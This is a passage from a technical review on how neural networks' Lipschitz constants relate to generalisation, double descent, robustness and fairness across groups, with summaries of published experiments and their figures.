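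For each network they computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at every test image and took the average. This measures the response to random changes in the input. If we add independent noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every pixel, the expected squared change in the output is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\,\Delta x\|^2 = \epsilon\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The measure therefore averages over directions as well as over images, whereas the Lipschitz constant takes the worst of both.

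On every dataset, networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller generalisation gap. The networks included 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 trained on CIFAR-100. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Four changes each reduced both the gap and the norm: using correct labels instead of random ones, adding shifted copies of the training images, using ReLU instead of an activation that flattens out, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset.

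The slopes in this study are those of the class probabilities, after softmax, so they depend on the network's confidence as well as on the steepness of its scores. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure. A network that is confident on most test images can therefore have a small average norm even if its scores are steep. Since networks tend to be less sure of images they get wrong, some of the correlation may come from confidence and not from smoothness. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that slopes of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as we would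 expect for confident mistakes.

The original measure, the Jacobian norm after softmax, correlated only weakly with test loss in convolutional networks. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, compared VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.116. The Jacobian norm of the raw scores had a correlation of 0.414. Their own measure, the variance of the raw scores' response to random input noise, reached 0.648 and took less than a tenth of the time to compute.

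In a wider set of convolutional networks, the correlation between the logarithms of this variance and of the test loss was 0.97. The scale of the scores may account for part of that, because doubling every score quadruples the variance and roughly doubles the loss on confident mistakes without changing any prediction. Forouzesh and colleagues explain the link differently. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, its remaining loss comes mostly from how much its predictions vary between training runs, and they derive an approximate relation, which they describe as crude, between that variation and sensitivity to noise.

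Both studies are about average sensitivity. There is reason to expect a weaker link between worst-case sensitivity and generalisation, because the test error is itself an average. Suppose we give a classifier a very steep spike that changes its output for one input in a million. The spike can make the Lipschitz constant as large as we like, but it changes the test error by at most one in a million.

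### Wider networks and double descent

As a neural network gets larger, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again. Researchers call this curve double descent. The peak usually comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit every training example. In the classical view, error falls at first because a larger model can capture more of the pattern, then rises as the model begins to fit noise, with no second fall.

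A linear model suggests why slopes might peak there too. Suppose one example has features $(1, 0)$ and label 0, and another has features $(1, 0.1)$ and label 1. With two weights and two equations to satisfy, the model is at the threshold, and the only solution is $w = (0, 10)$, which has slope 10. Adding a third feature, 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, takes the model past the threshold, so many solutions fit. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, about $(0, 0.099, 0.990)$, which has a slope just below 1. In a neural network, the extra features are computed from the same input, so the slope with respect to that input needn't fall in the same way.

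In experiments, a smaller constant often goes with better generalisation. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised and no regularisation. They varied the width up to 64 channels in the first stage and measured the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images. As width increased, both this measure and the test error rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the threshold was at 14 channels for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets. The product bound also peaked near the threshold.

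Khromov and Singh found the same pattern for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. The largest Jacobian norm, the average norm and the product bound all rose and fell with the test loss, so the result doesn't depend on which of the earlier estimates we trust. They report similar trends for fully connected networks and vision transformers on other datasets.

In these experiments, width changes both the slope and the test error, so it could affect each of them separately. Gamba and colleagues suggest a connection through the weights. Let the first layer compute $z = \theta x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of a single output with respect to $z$. The gradient with respect to the input is $\theta^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to the weights is $g x^\top$. Comparing their lengths gives

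$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \|\theta\|_2\,\|g\| \;=\; \frac{\|\theta\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|.$$

If small changes to the first layer's weights $\theta$ barely affect the output, small changes to the input $x$ can't affect it much either, unless $\theta$ is large or $x$ is small. Gamba and colleagues also found that the training loss curves most sharply in the weights near the interpolation threshold. Insensitivity to the weights may therefore be what helps wide networks generalise, and a small input slope may be a by-product.

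### Label noise can lower the constant

Suppose the correct label is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, and we flip each training label with probability $q$. A network too small to memorise the flips minimises squared error by predicting the average label on each side, which is $1-2q$ on the right and $-(1-2q)$ on the left. The jump at zero has height $2(1-2q)$, which is 2 without noise, 1 when a quarter of the labels are flipped, and 0 when half are. If the network spreads the jump over a fixed width, its Lipschitz constant falls in proportion to the height. At $q = 1/2$ the constant is 0, but the network predicts 0 everywhere and has learned nothing about the correct label.

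A network large enough to memorise flipped labels needs a steeper function to do so, because its output must change between neighbouring points with different labels. Khromov and Singh therefore expected the Lipschitz constant to rise with label noise until the network could no longer fit it, and then to fall. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The largest Jacobian norm did rise and then fall as the network learned less, and the turning point came at higher noise levels in wider networks.

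With heavy noise, then, a low constant can mean that training has failed. Even among networks that fit the noise, a lower constant does not always mean better generalisation. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, but if all the labels are random, none of these networks can be expected to beat guessing on new images.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a minimum for the Lipschitz constant of models that fit noisy data. Take $n$ examples with $d$ input dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, then under certain assumptions

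$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The main assumption, isoperimetry, says that a smooth function of a random input is nearly constant. More exactly, for inputs scaled to length about 1, the probability that a function with constant $L$ differs from its mean by more than $t$ is at most about $e^{-dt^2/L^2}$, up to constants. Gaussian data satisfy this. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

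1. A function that is nearly constant can't follow random noise. For one fixed function with constant $L$, the chance of matching the noise at $n$ points is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
2. A model with $p$ parameters can produce about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.
3. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the bound.

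CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. With a million parameters, the constant must be at least about 12, and a constant of 1 needs about 154 million parameters. Fitting $n$ labels needs only about $n$ parameters, so fitting them smoothly needs about $d$ times as many. This agrees with the second half of the double descent curve, where wider networks are smoother. But the law only allows a large network to be smooth, and doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution.

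The argument also works in reverse as a generalisation bound. If $p$ is well below $nd/L^2$, no function in the class can fit noise, so the class has low Rademacher complexity. Bubeck and Sellke present this as an improved bound for classes of smooth functions. The bound depends on the true Lipschitz constant and the number of parameters, so it avoids the looseness of the product bound. But applying it to a large network requires knowing the network's true constant.

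Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. If they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, the relevant $d$ could be far below 3,072, and a smooth fit would need fewer parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may already allow a smooth fit. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on the standard inequality for bounded functions only when the constant is below about $\sqrt d$. The law of robustness gives about this value as the smallest possible constant when $p$ is about equal to $n$, so it adds little for smaller models.

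### Ranking networks by their layer norms

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the largest comparison of possible predictors, testing over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The main set covered 2,187 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10, with three values for each of seven features: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, so that differences in fit wouldn't explain differences in the generalisation gap.

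To score a measure, they took every pair of networks and counted 1 if the network with the higher value also had the larger gap, and −1 if it had the smaller gap. The average over pairs is Kendall's rank correlation. A measure can score well just because it varies with depth, so they also computed an average over pairs that differ in only one feature. The table gives both averages, along with the score when only depth changes. A useful measure should have a clearly positive score in every column.

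| Measure | All pairs | One feature changed | Only depth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The bound based on spectral norms, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was negative for each of the seven features. The correlation was most negative for depth, because every extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms, while the deeper networks in this study had smaller generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues tried removing and replacing parts of the bound, but the correlation stayed negative. Sharpness, the best measure in the table, depends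 on how far the weights can move before the training error rises.

One likely weakness is that the product of spectral norms isn't a property of the function that the network computes. Take the earlier network $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Multiply the first unit's incoming weight by $\lambda$ and divide its outgoing weight by $\lambda$. The network still computes $|x|$, but its product bound becomes

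$$\sqrt{\lambda^2+1}\,\sqrt{\lambda^{-2}+1} = \lambda + \frac1\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 100$, the bound is 100.01 instead of 2. The predictions are the same, so the test error is too. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. It doesn't change either, because each route through the unit includes both weights, and their product stays the same. This may be one reason the path norm did better.

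These results count against the product bound as a predictor, but they don't show that slopes measured on data would also predict poorly. Jiang and colleagues also explain why even a strong correlation could mislead. A change in depth or batch size might lower a measure, which then narrows the generalisation gap, or it might affect the measure and the gap independently. Lowering the measure by other means would help only in the first case. The spectral bound gave much less information about the gap once depth was known.

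### Lowering the constant during training

A more direct test of cause is to lower the constant and see whether the test error falls. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) proposed spectral norm regularisation for this purpose. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|A_i\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Gouk and colleagues (2021) instead cap the norm of each layer, scaling its weights down whenever an update pushes the norm over the limit. Gamba and colleagues cite Gouk and colleagues' work as evidence that explicit regularisation of the constant improves performance in practice.

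The results in earlier sections are more mixed. On house-number photographs, spectral norm regularisation had the same test error as plain weight decay, 1.7%, and Lipschitz-margin training had a higher error. Parseval training lowered the error on CIFAR images by about one percentage point at most, although it also changed things other than the layer norms. Penalising the slope of the loss in ResNeXt-34 left the error almost unchanged. All nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section had smaller local constants than the ordinary network but larger generalisation gaps.

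Double descent experiments give more support to a causal link. When Khromov and Singh explicitly limited the constant, the peaks in test loss and in the Lipschitz estimates both became less pronounced. A smoothness penalty may therefore help most where training would otherwise produce an unusually steep function. A penalty that doesn't help doesn't rule out a causal role for smoothness. As Jiang and colleagues point out, it may have made the training loss harder to minimise or duplicated an effect that the optimiser already has.

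Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, return to the product of layer constants and use it in training. (An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.) They trace the looseness of the product to units that never respond to the input, to biases, to the way weights are scaled between layers, and to matrices that stretch some directions much more than others. They argue that suitable design can reduce this looseness and that training can remove it. Their networks replace each ReLU with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$, whose derivative has length 1 everywhere, so no unit switches off and shrinks a change passing through it. During training they add $\mu$ times the product bound to the loss and regularly multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of the bound to its target, so the penalty's weight rises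 while the bound is above the target and falls while it is below.

They trained classifiers on MNIST with ten upper limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, and compared six methods. Their own method had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 lowered that method's training loss about 65,000-fold, yet test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit. Networks with very different limits generalised about equally well, though MNIST is so easy that it leaves little room for a difference in accuracy.

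In a second experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders with a constant of at most 1, measured with a norm that each network learned. Their method reconstructed both training and test images more accurately than the other methods for every code length they tried. With a code of 32 numbers, its training error was 23% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. Most of the other constrained networks only matched principal component analysis. Every network had the same limit of 1, so the improvement came from fitting the images better within that limit, not from a smaller constant.

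## Can the constant show whether a model serves every subpopulation equally?

A Lipschitz constant can't show by itself whether a model serves every subpopulation equally well. Group fairness requires a statistic such as the error rate to be similar across subpopulations. Error rates depend on the correct answers, which aren't used to calculate the constant. A separate constant for each group is more informative, but researchers have rarely measured one for demographic groups. Most of the evidence concerns related quantities, such as how far an attacker must move an input to change the prediction.

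### One constant for the whole model

A model with a small Lipschitz constant can still fail an entire group. Suppose we test a model on 1,000 people, and the correct answer is "no" for all 900 members of one group and "yes" for all 100 members of another. A model that always answers "no" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible, and is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every member of the smaller group.

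Equal accuracy and equal constants don't show that a model serves two groups equally either. In another constructed example, the model classifies every member of groups A and B correctly and has constant 1 on each group. Its margin is 2 for every member of A and 0.2 for every member of B. The certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the constant, so it is 1.41 for A and 0.141 for B, which gives members of B a tenth of the protection.

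The ratio of constant to margin also appears in a theorem about fairness. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) considers two models $h$ and $h'$, for example one trained normally and one trained with added noise to protect privacy. For any group $E$, their accuracies on the group differ by at most

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_{X,Y}}{|\text{margin of } h|}\;\Big|\;E\right]\,\|h-h'\|.$$

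Here $L_{X,Y}$ limits how fast the margin changes when the model changes, unlike the usual constant, which is defined with respect to the input, but the margin plays the same role. If $L_{X,Y}$ is equal for everyone, the bound for group B is ten times the bound for group A.

A Lipschitz constant limits the gap in average loss between two groups if we also know how far apart their representations are. Suppose the loss changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between representations. If we can pair the members of the two groups so that partners have the same correct label and lie within 0.1 of each other, the groups' average losses differ by at most $0.1C$, though they may not differ at all even when this bound is large. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) proves a result of this type for a loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, and uses the result to justify training that pulls together the representations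 of examples with the same label from different groups.

### A constant for each group

We could instead estimate a constant for each group by taking the largest Jacobian norm among its members. This creates a sampling problem, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. As a constructed example, let the Jacobian norms in both groups follow the same exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected maximum of $n$ draws is

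$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n,$$

which is about 9.8 for 10,000 people and 5.2 for 100. The smaller group looks almost twice as smooth, although the model treats the groups identically.

We can remove this bias by comparing samples of equal size. We draw 100 people from the larger group, record the maximum, and repeat this many times. The average is then 5.2, the same as the expected value for the smaller group. But the maximum of 100 draws still has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a gap of 1 or 2 between the groups could easily be chance.

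Quantiles are more stable. In the example, 95% of people in each group have a norm below 3.0. An estimate of that value has a standard deviation of about 0.44 with 100 people and 0.04 with 10,000. A quantile leaves out the steepest inputs, so it no longer estimates the Lipschitz constant. It also has to be low enough to estimate from the smaller group, since the 99th percentile of 100 people depends on one or two of them. With either remedy, we can shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the gap each time to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

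Even exact constants for each group would be hard to interpret. A constant of 0 on one group, for example, could mean that the encoder has collapsed that group to a single point. Also, if the correct answer changes faster with the input in one group than in another, an accurate model has to be steeper for the first group.

Very few papers appear to report Lipschitz constants for separate demographic groups. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) reports one estimate for each model, not for each group. It estimates the constant because smoothness is desirable for individual fairness, which *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines through a Lipschitz condition. The estimate is the largest ratio of score difference to input distance over pairs of people in datasets such as law school records, and the 2019 paper notes that this is a lower bound.

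### Distance to the decision boundary

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) compares how far members of different groups are from the nearest decision boundary. It defines a model as having robustness bias if one group is significantly closer to a boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else. Its illustration uses two classifiers that accuracy can't distinguish, because both get every point right. An attacker who can move each point up to a fixed distance can get 70% of one subgroup and only 30% of the other misclassified by the first classifier, compared with 30% of each subgroup by the second.

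Close to an input $x$, we can approximate the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear:

$$d(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|}.$$

This ratio divides the size of the score by the local slope, so a group can be easy to attack because its scores are small, because the model is steep around its members, or for both reasons.

Nanda and colleagues used this formula only in a training penalty. To measure robustness bias in deep networks, they ran two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which give upper bounds on the distance. They also used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an input and finds a radius within which, with high probability, the averaged prediction can't change. This radius applies to the averaged predictions, not to those of the original network.

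The distances can be computed exactly for linear classifiers. Across 151 groups in five classification tasks, each attack agreed with the exact computation 125 times on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. Randomised smoothing agreed 101 times, which isn't far above the 75 or so expected from guessing.

The clearest demographic result came from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. The networks classified each face into one of five age ranges, though Nanda and colleagues note that predicting age from faces is a flawed task. Predictions were less robust for photographs of Black people than for the rest in every model, and more robust for photographs of Asian people. For some age ranges, such as 15–25, the result depended on the model. Adience, another set of face photographs, showed almost no gap in robustness between men and women.

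Some of these gaps may come from differences in accuracy between groups. The summary score is based on the share of a group that the model classifies correctly and that lies more than $\tau$ from the boundary. At $\tau=0$ this is the group's accuracy. If a model is right about 80% of one group and 60% of another, the second group scores 25% lower even if the correctly classified members of both are equally far from the boundary. The UTKFace models were only 66% to 71% accurate, so differences in accuracy could affect their scores. The formal definition of robustness bias avoids this problem by comparing only correctly classified inputs.

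Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gap between groups. On CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, the groups' distances to the boundary became more alike. The paper doesn't report the local constants and margins separately, so we can't tell which of them the penalty changed.

### Attacks on autoencoders across age and sex

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, came closer to measuring a local constant for each group. A variational autoencoder turns each image into a probability distribution over codes and reconstructs the image from a code. They trained such models on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and drew 60 photographs each of young men, young women, old men and old women. Their procedure had three steps:

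1. Search for the change to a photograph that moves its code the most, without changing any pixel by more than $c$.
2. Reconstruct the original and the altered photograph.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the two reconstructions.

Dividing this distance by $c$ gives a lower estimate of the local Lipschitz constant when inputs are measured in the $\infty$-norm. Because $c$ and the sample size are the same for every group, the comparison avoids the sampling problem described above.

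In the standard model, the reconstructions of old women had the highest median movement. Old women were also the smallest group in the data, followed by old men. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because women as a whole were less robust than men even though the data contained more women.

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training pushes the models' codes towards a standard normal distribution. Raising it from 1 to 5 made every group more robust, but old women remained the least robust. At 10, robustness was about as poor as at 1.

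Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then ran an age classifier on the reconstructions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Subgroup | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=1$, attacked | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=5$, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 66.7 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Young women | 90.0 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Old men | 96.7 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| Old women | 88.3 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 76.7 |

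At $\beta=5$, the attack lowered accuracy by 13 points for old women and by at most 3 for any other group. Some altered photographs of old women had codes surrounded by the codes of young women, and their reconstructions looked younger. But at $\beta=1$, young women lost the most accuracy, and old women lost no more than old men. One photograph out of 60 changes a result by 1.7 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The attacks also visibly changed the photographs, so the estimates may miss steeper slopes very close to the originals.

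### Gaps between classes after adversarial training

Far more evidence exists on classes, such as cats and cars, than on demographic groups. All examples in a class have the same correct label, while members of a demographic group can have different ones, and a classifier that does worse on cats isn't unfair to anyone. These studies can show that training for robustness affects some parts of the data more than others, but not that it harms particular groups of people.

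In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one on adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
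|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

On unaltered images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Adversarial training usually makes a network much less steep near the data, as it did in Yang and colleagues' comparison. A network can therefore become much less steep while the gap between classes widens.

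Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every image in all four classes, so its accuracy was equal across them, at zero. Adversarial training raised this accuracy in every class, but much more for cars than for cats, which made the classes unequal.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the gap can widen while the constant stays the same. They considered two classes with Gaussian distributions, one more spread out than the other. The best linear classifiers for unaltered and attacked inputs have the same weights, and therefore the same slope. They differ only in where the boundary lies.

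We can see this with a single input number $x$. Let the spread-out class have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the compact class mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The score is $x-t$, and the classifier chooses the spread-out class when the score is positive. Without an attacker, the best threshold is $t=-0.34$, with error rates of 12.1% for the spread-out class and 4.8% for the compact one. If an attacker can move $x$ by 1, the best threshold is $t=0.24$, and the error rates on unaltered inputs become 18.9% and 1.3%. The gap between the two classes' error rates more than doubles, although the score's Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases.

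Xu and colleagues describe the accuracy gaps between classes in ordinary networks as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with their own error rates of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found clear gaps in ordinary networks and usually larger ones after adversarial training. Different architectures performed poorly on mostly the same classes, and changing the optimiser or weight decay made little difference. Benz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the data. Cats and dogs, for example, share many features, so networks often confuse them.

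### Absolute and relative gaps among 22 robust models

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared classes in 22 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Each image gets a score of

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\{p_y - \max_{j\neq y}p_j,\;0\},$$

where $p_y$ is the output for the correct class on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if the model is wrong and at most about 1.25. Averaging it over the images of each class gives that class's robustness score.

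Shah and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the distance to a wrong answer, but it can't be one for every network, because the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ doesn't depend on how steep the network is. If a network is fully confident at one point and changes its answer 0.01 away, the score at that point is still 1.25. Differences in the score between classes are therefore differences in margin, not in the local constant. The average score still carries some information about robustness. For the CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with the RobustBench ranking was 0.66, and 0.87 after the outputs were rescaled.

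Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Shah and colleagues report that more robust models treat classes less equally, judging by the difference between the highest and lowest class scores. They also computed a Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by the mean score. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models.

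| Model | Average score | Weakest class | Highest minus lowest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

Across all 17 models, the average score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the absolute gap, −0.81 with the Gini coefficient and 0.93 with the weakest class's score. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger absolute gaps, smaller relative gaps and better-protected weakest classes. Wu2020 has the smallest absolute gap largely because all its scores are low. Choosing it as the fairest model would give every class less protection than Augustin_WRN_ext gives its weakest class.

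The ImageNet gaps are less certain. Shah and colleagues' formula puts the scores of all ten CIFAR-10 classes within 0.069 of their true values with 95% confidence, given 1,000 images per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 50 test images for each, so the same formula gives a margin of 0.41. Taking the highest and lowest of 1,000 noisy averages also exaggerates the gap, for the same reason that the maximum of a sample grows with the sample's size. The reported gaps, from 1.13 to 1.23, are close to the largest possible value.

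### Curvature and group gaps

Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs*, measured how tightly representations bend instead of how far they stretch. They calculated the curvature of the surface formed by each class's representations, using 13 models and three datasets. Classes with more curved surfaces tended to have lower accuracy, even when every class had the same number of training images. This correlation grew stronger during training, while the link between accuracy and how well the surfaces were separated grew weaker. Curvature can rise a thousandfold without changing the Lipschitz constant, as the circles in the first section showed, so the constant may not reflect these differences. But this study, too, compares classes rather than groups of people.

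In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue that if a model's loss is more sharply curved for one demographic group than for another, the model can have similar error rates for both on familiar data but lose that balance when the data change. In their experiments, the curvature was often much larger for the minority than for the majority. Their method, CUMA, penalises the difference between the two groups' distributions of curvature.

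They trained models to predict income from US census data collected before 1996 and measured the gap between men and women as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, in percentage points.

| Training | Data from before 1996 | Data from 2014 | Data from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.45 | 14.28 | 14.65 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.92 | 8.25 | 10.16 |
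| CUMA | 4.77 | 6.33 | 8.20 |

(Adversarial debiasing trains the model so that a second network can't infer a person's sex from its output. Wang and colleagues give its 2015 figure as 12.35 elsewhere in the paper.)

CUMA had the smallest gap on all three sets, with accuracy about one point below ordinary training. However, its gap was already the smallest on the old data, and it grew by 3.4 points by 2015, compared with 4.2 for adversarial debiasing. Much of CUMA's advantage may therefore come from starting with a smaller gap.

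The method also doesn't test Lipschitz constants. Wang and colleagues define curvature through second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights, while a Lipschitz constant limits first derivatives with respect to the input. Their practical formula for curvature changes the input instead of the weights, so it isn't clear which quantity the training matched.

Rathore (2026), in *Causal Manifold Fairness*, uses the Jacobian directly. The method trains an autoencoder on pairs, each consisting of a person's data and a counterfactual version with a different sensitive attribute, such as gender. If $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at a code $z$, the matrix

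$$G(z) = J(z)^\top J(z)$$

describes how the decoder stretches distances near $z$, and its largest eigenvalue is the square of $J$'s spectral norm. The training penalises differences in $G$ between the two versions, along with differences in second derivatives. If the versions have equal $G$, the decoder has the same local slope for both.

Rathore tested the method only on synthetic data. The points lay on a spiral that was 1.5 times as wide for one value of a binary attribute. The difference in $G$ was 0.018, compared with 16.387 for an ordinary autoencoder, and the difference in second derivatives was 0.046, compared with 4.317. Accuracy in predicting the target fell only slightly, from 100% to 99.5%, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.070 to 0.754.

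The penalty on geometry may have contributed little to these results. The training also pulls the codes of the two versions together. Once the codes are identical, $G$ and the second derivatives are identical too, because the decoder receives only the code. The decoder must then reconstruct both versions as the same point, which would explain the larger reconstruction error. The comparison doesn't include a model with matched codes and no geometric penalty, so we can't tell what the penalty added.

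### Smoothness penalties and the worst-off group

There also appear to be few direct tests of how a Lipschitz penalty affects the worst-off demographic group. *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest evidence, again using classes as groups. It penalised the slope of the loss with respect to every hidden layer and varied the strength of the penalty between classes.

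They derive the strength from a problem with one input. If examples like $x$ have density $q(x)$ and their labels have uncertainty $I(x)$, the penalty at $x$ should be proportional to

$$\frac{I(x)^{3/5}}{q(x)^{2/5}}.$$

A group that is ten times rarer and has four times the label uncertainty should therefore get a penalty about 5.8 times as strong. For deep networks the formula is only a heuristic. Cao and colleagues estimate $q$ from the size of each class and $I$ from the validation error of an ordinary network.

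A constructed regression problem in the paper shows why one penalty strength doesn't suit every group. The data on the left are plentiful and the true curve rises and falls quickly, while the data on the right are sparse and noisy. A weak penalty lets the network fit the noise on the right, but a strong one flattens the real pattern on the left. Varying the strength between the two sides avoids both errors and produces a function that is steep on the left and smooth on the right. Forcing both groups to have the same Lipschitz constant would make the model worse for at least one of them.

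Cao and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and cars in CIFAR-10, and removed some images from those classes. They report that the varying penalty improved results on the rare and noisy classes without harming the others. This suggests that a Lipschitz penalty can help a group the model serves badly if the penalty's strength depends on the group.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found a similar pattern with a different penalty, on the squared size of the weights. In models trained normally, strong penalties did not lower the worst group's error and sometimes raised it. They did lower it in large models when training also gave more weight to examples from small groups.

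*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trained models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Without strong regularisation, the models did well on every group's training examples but still failed on new examples from the worst group. Adding strong regularisation raised accuracy for that group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three applications and kept average accuracy high. The average generalisation gap can therefore be small while one group's gap is large.

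*Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the size of the representations, including the sum of their singular values. On CelebA, accuracy for the two minority groups, both made up of people with blond hair, rose as the penalty grew and eventually passed the average accuracy. This isn't a Lipschitz penalty, because it doesn't limit how much the representation changes when the input changes. Shrinking every representation would also reduce it.

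### Measuring the worst-off group's errors

If the question is whom a model serves badly, we can measure its errors directly. Separate averages by age and by race may hide a problem that affects only one combination of the two. Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, avoid choosing the groups in advance. The user chooses some attributes and a minimum group size, such as 5% of the population. The method then estimates the average loss of the worst-served subpopulation of at least that size:

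1. Split the test data into two halves.
2. On one half, train a separate model to predict the loss from the chosen attributes.
3. On the other half, average the highest 5% of the predicted losses.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

They applied this to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. For the worst-served 5%, every model's error was about six times its average error.

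They also compared models that identify buildings and land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, DenseNet IRM had a lower average loss than CLIP WiSE-FT, 2.44 compared with 2.78, but a much higher loss on the worst-served subpopulations. The worst-case losses predicted later performance better than the averages did. On images from 2016 to 2018, DenseNet IRM had the higher average loss, 2.94 compared with 2.84, and for images from Africa its loss was 4.46 compared with 3.08.

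## Does defining fairness as a Lipschitz condition solve the problem?

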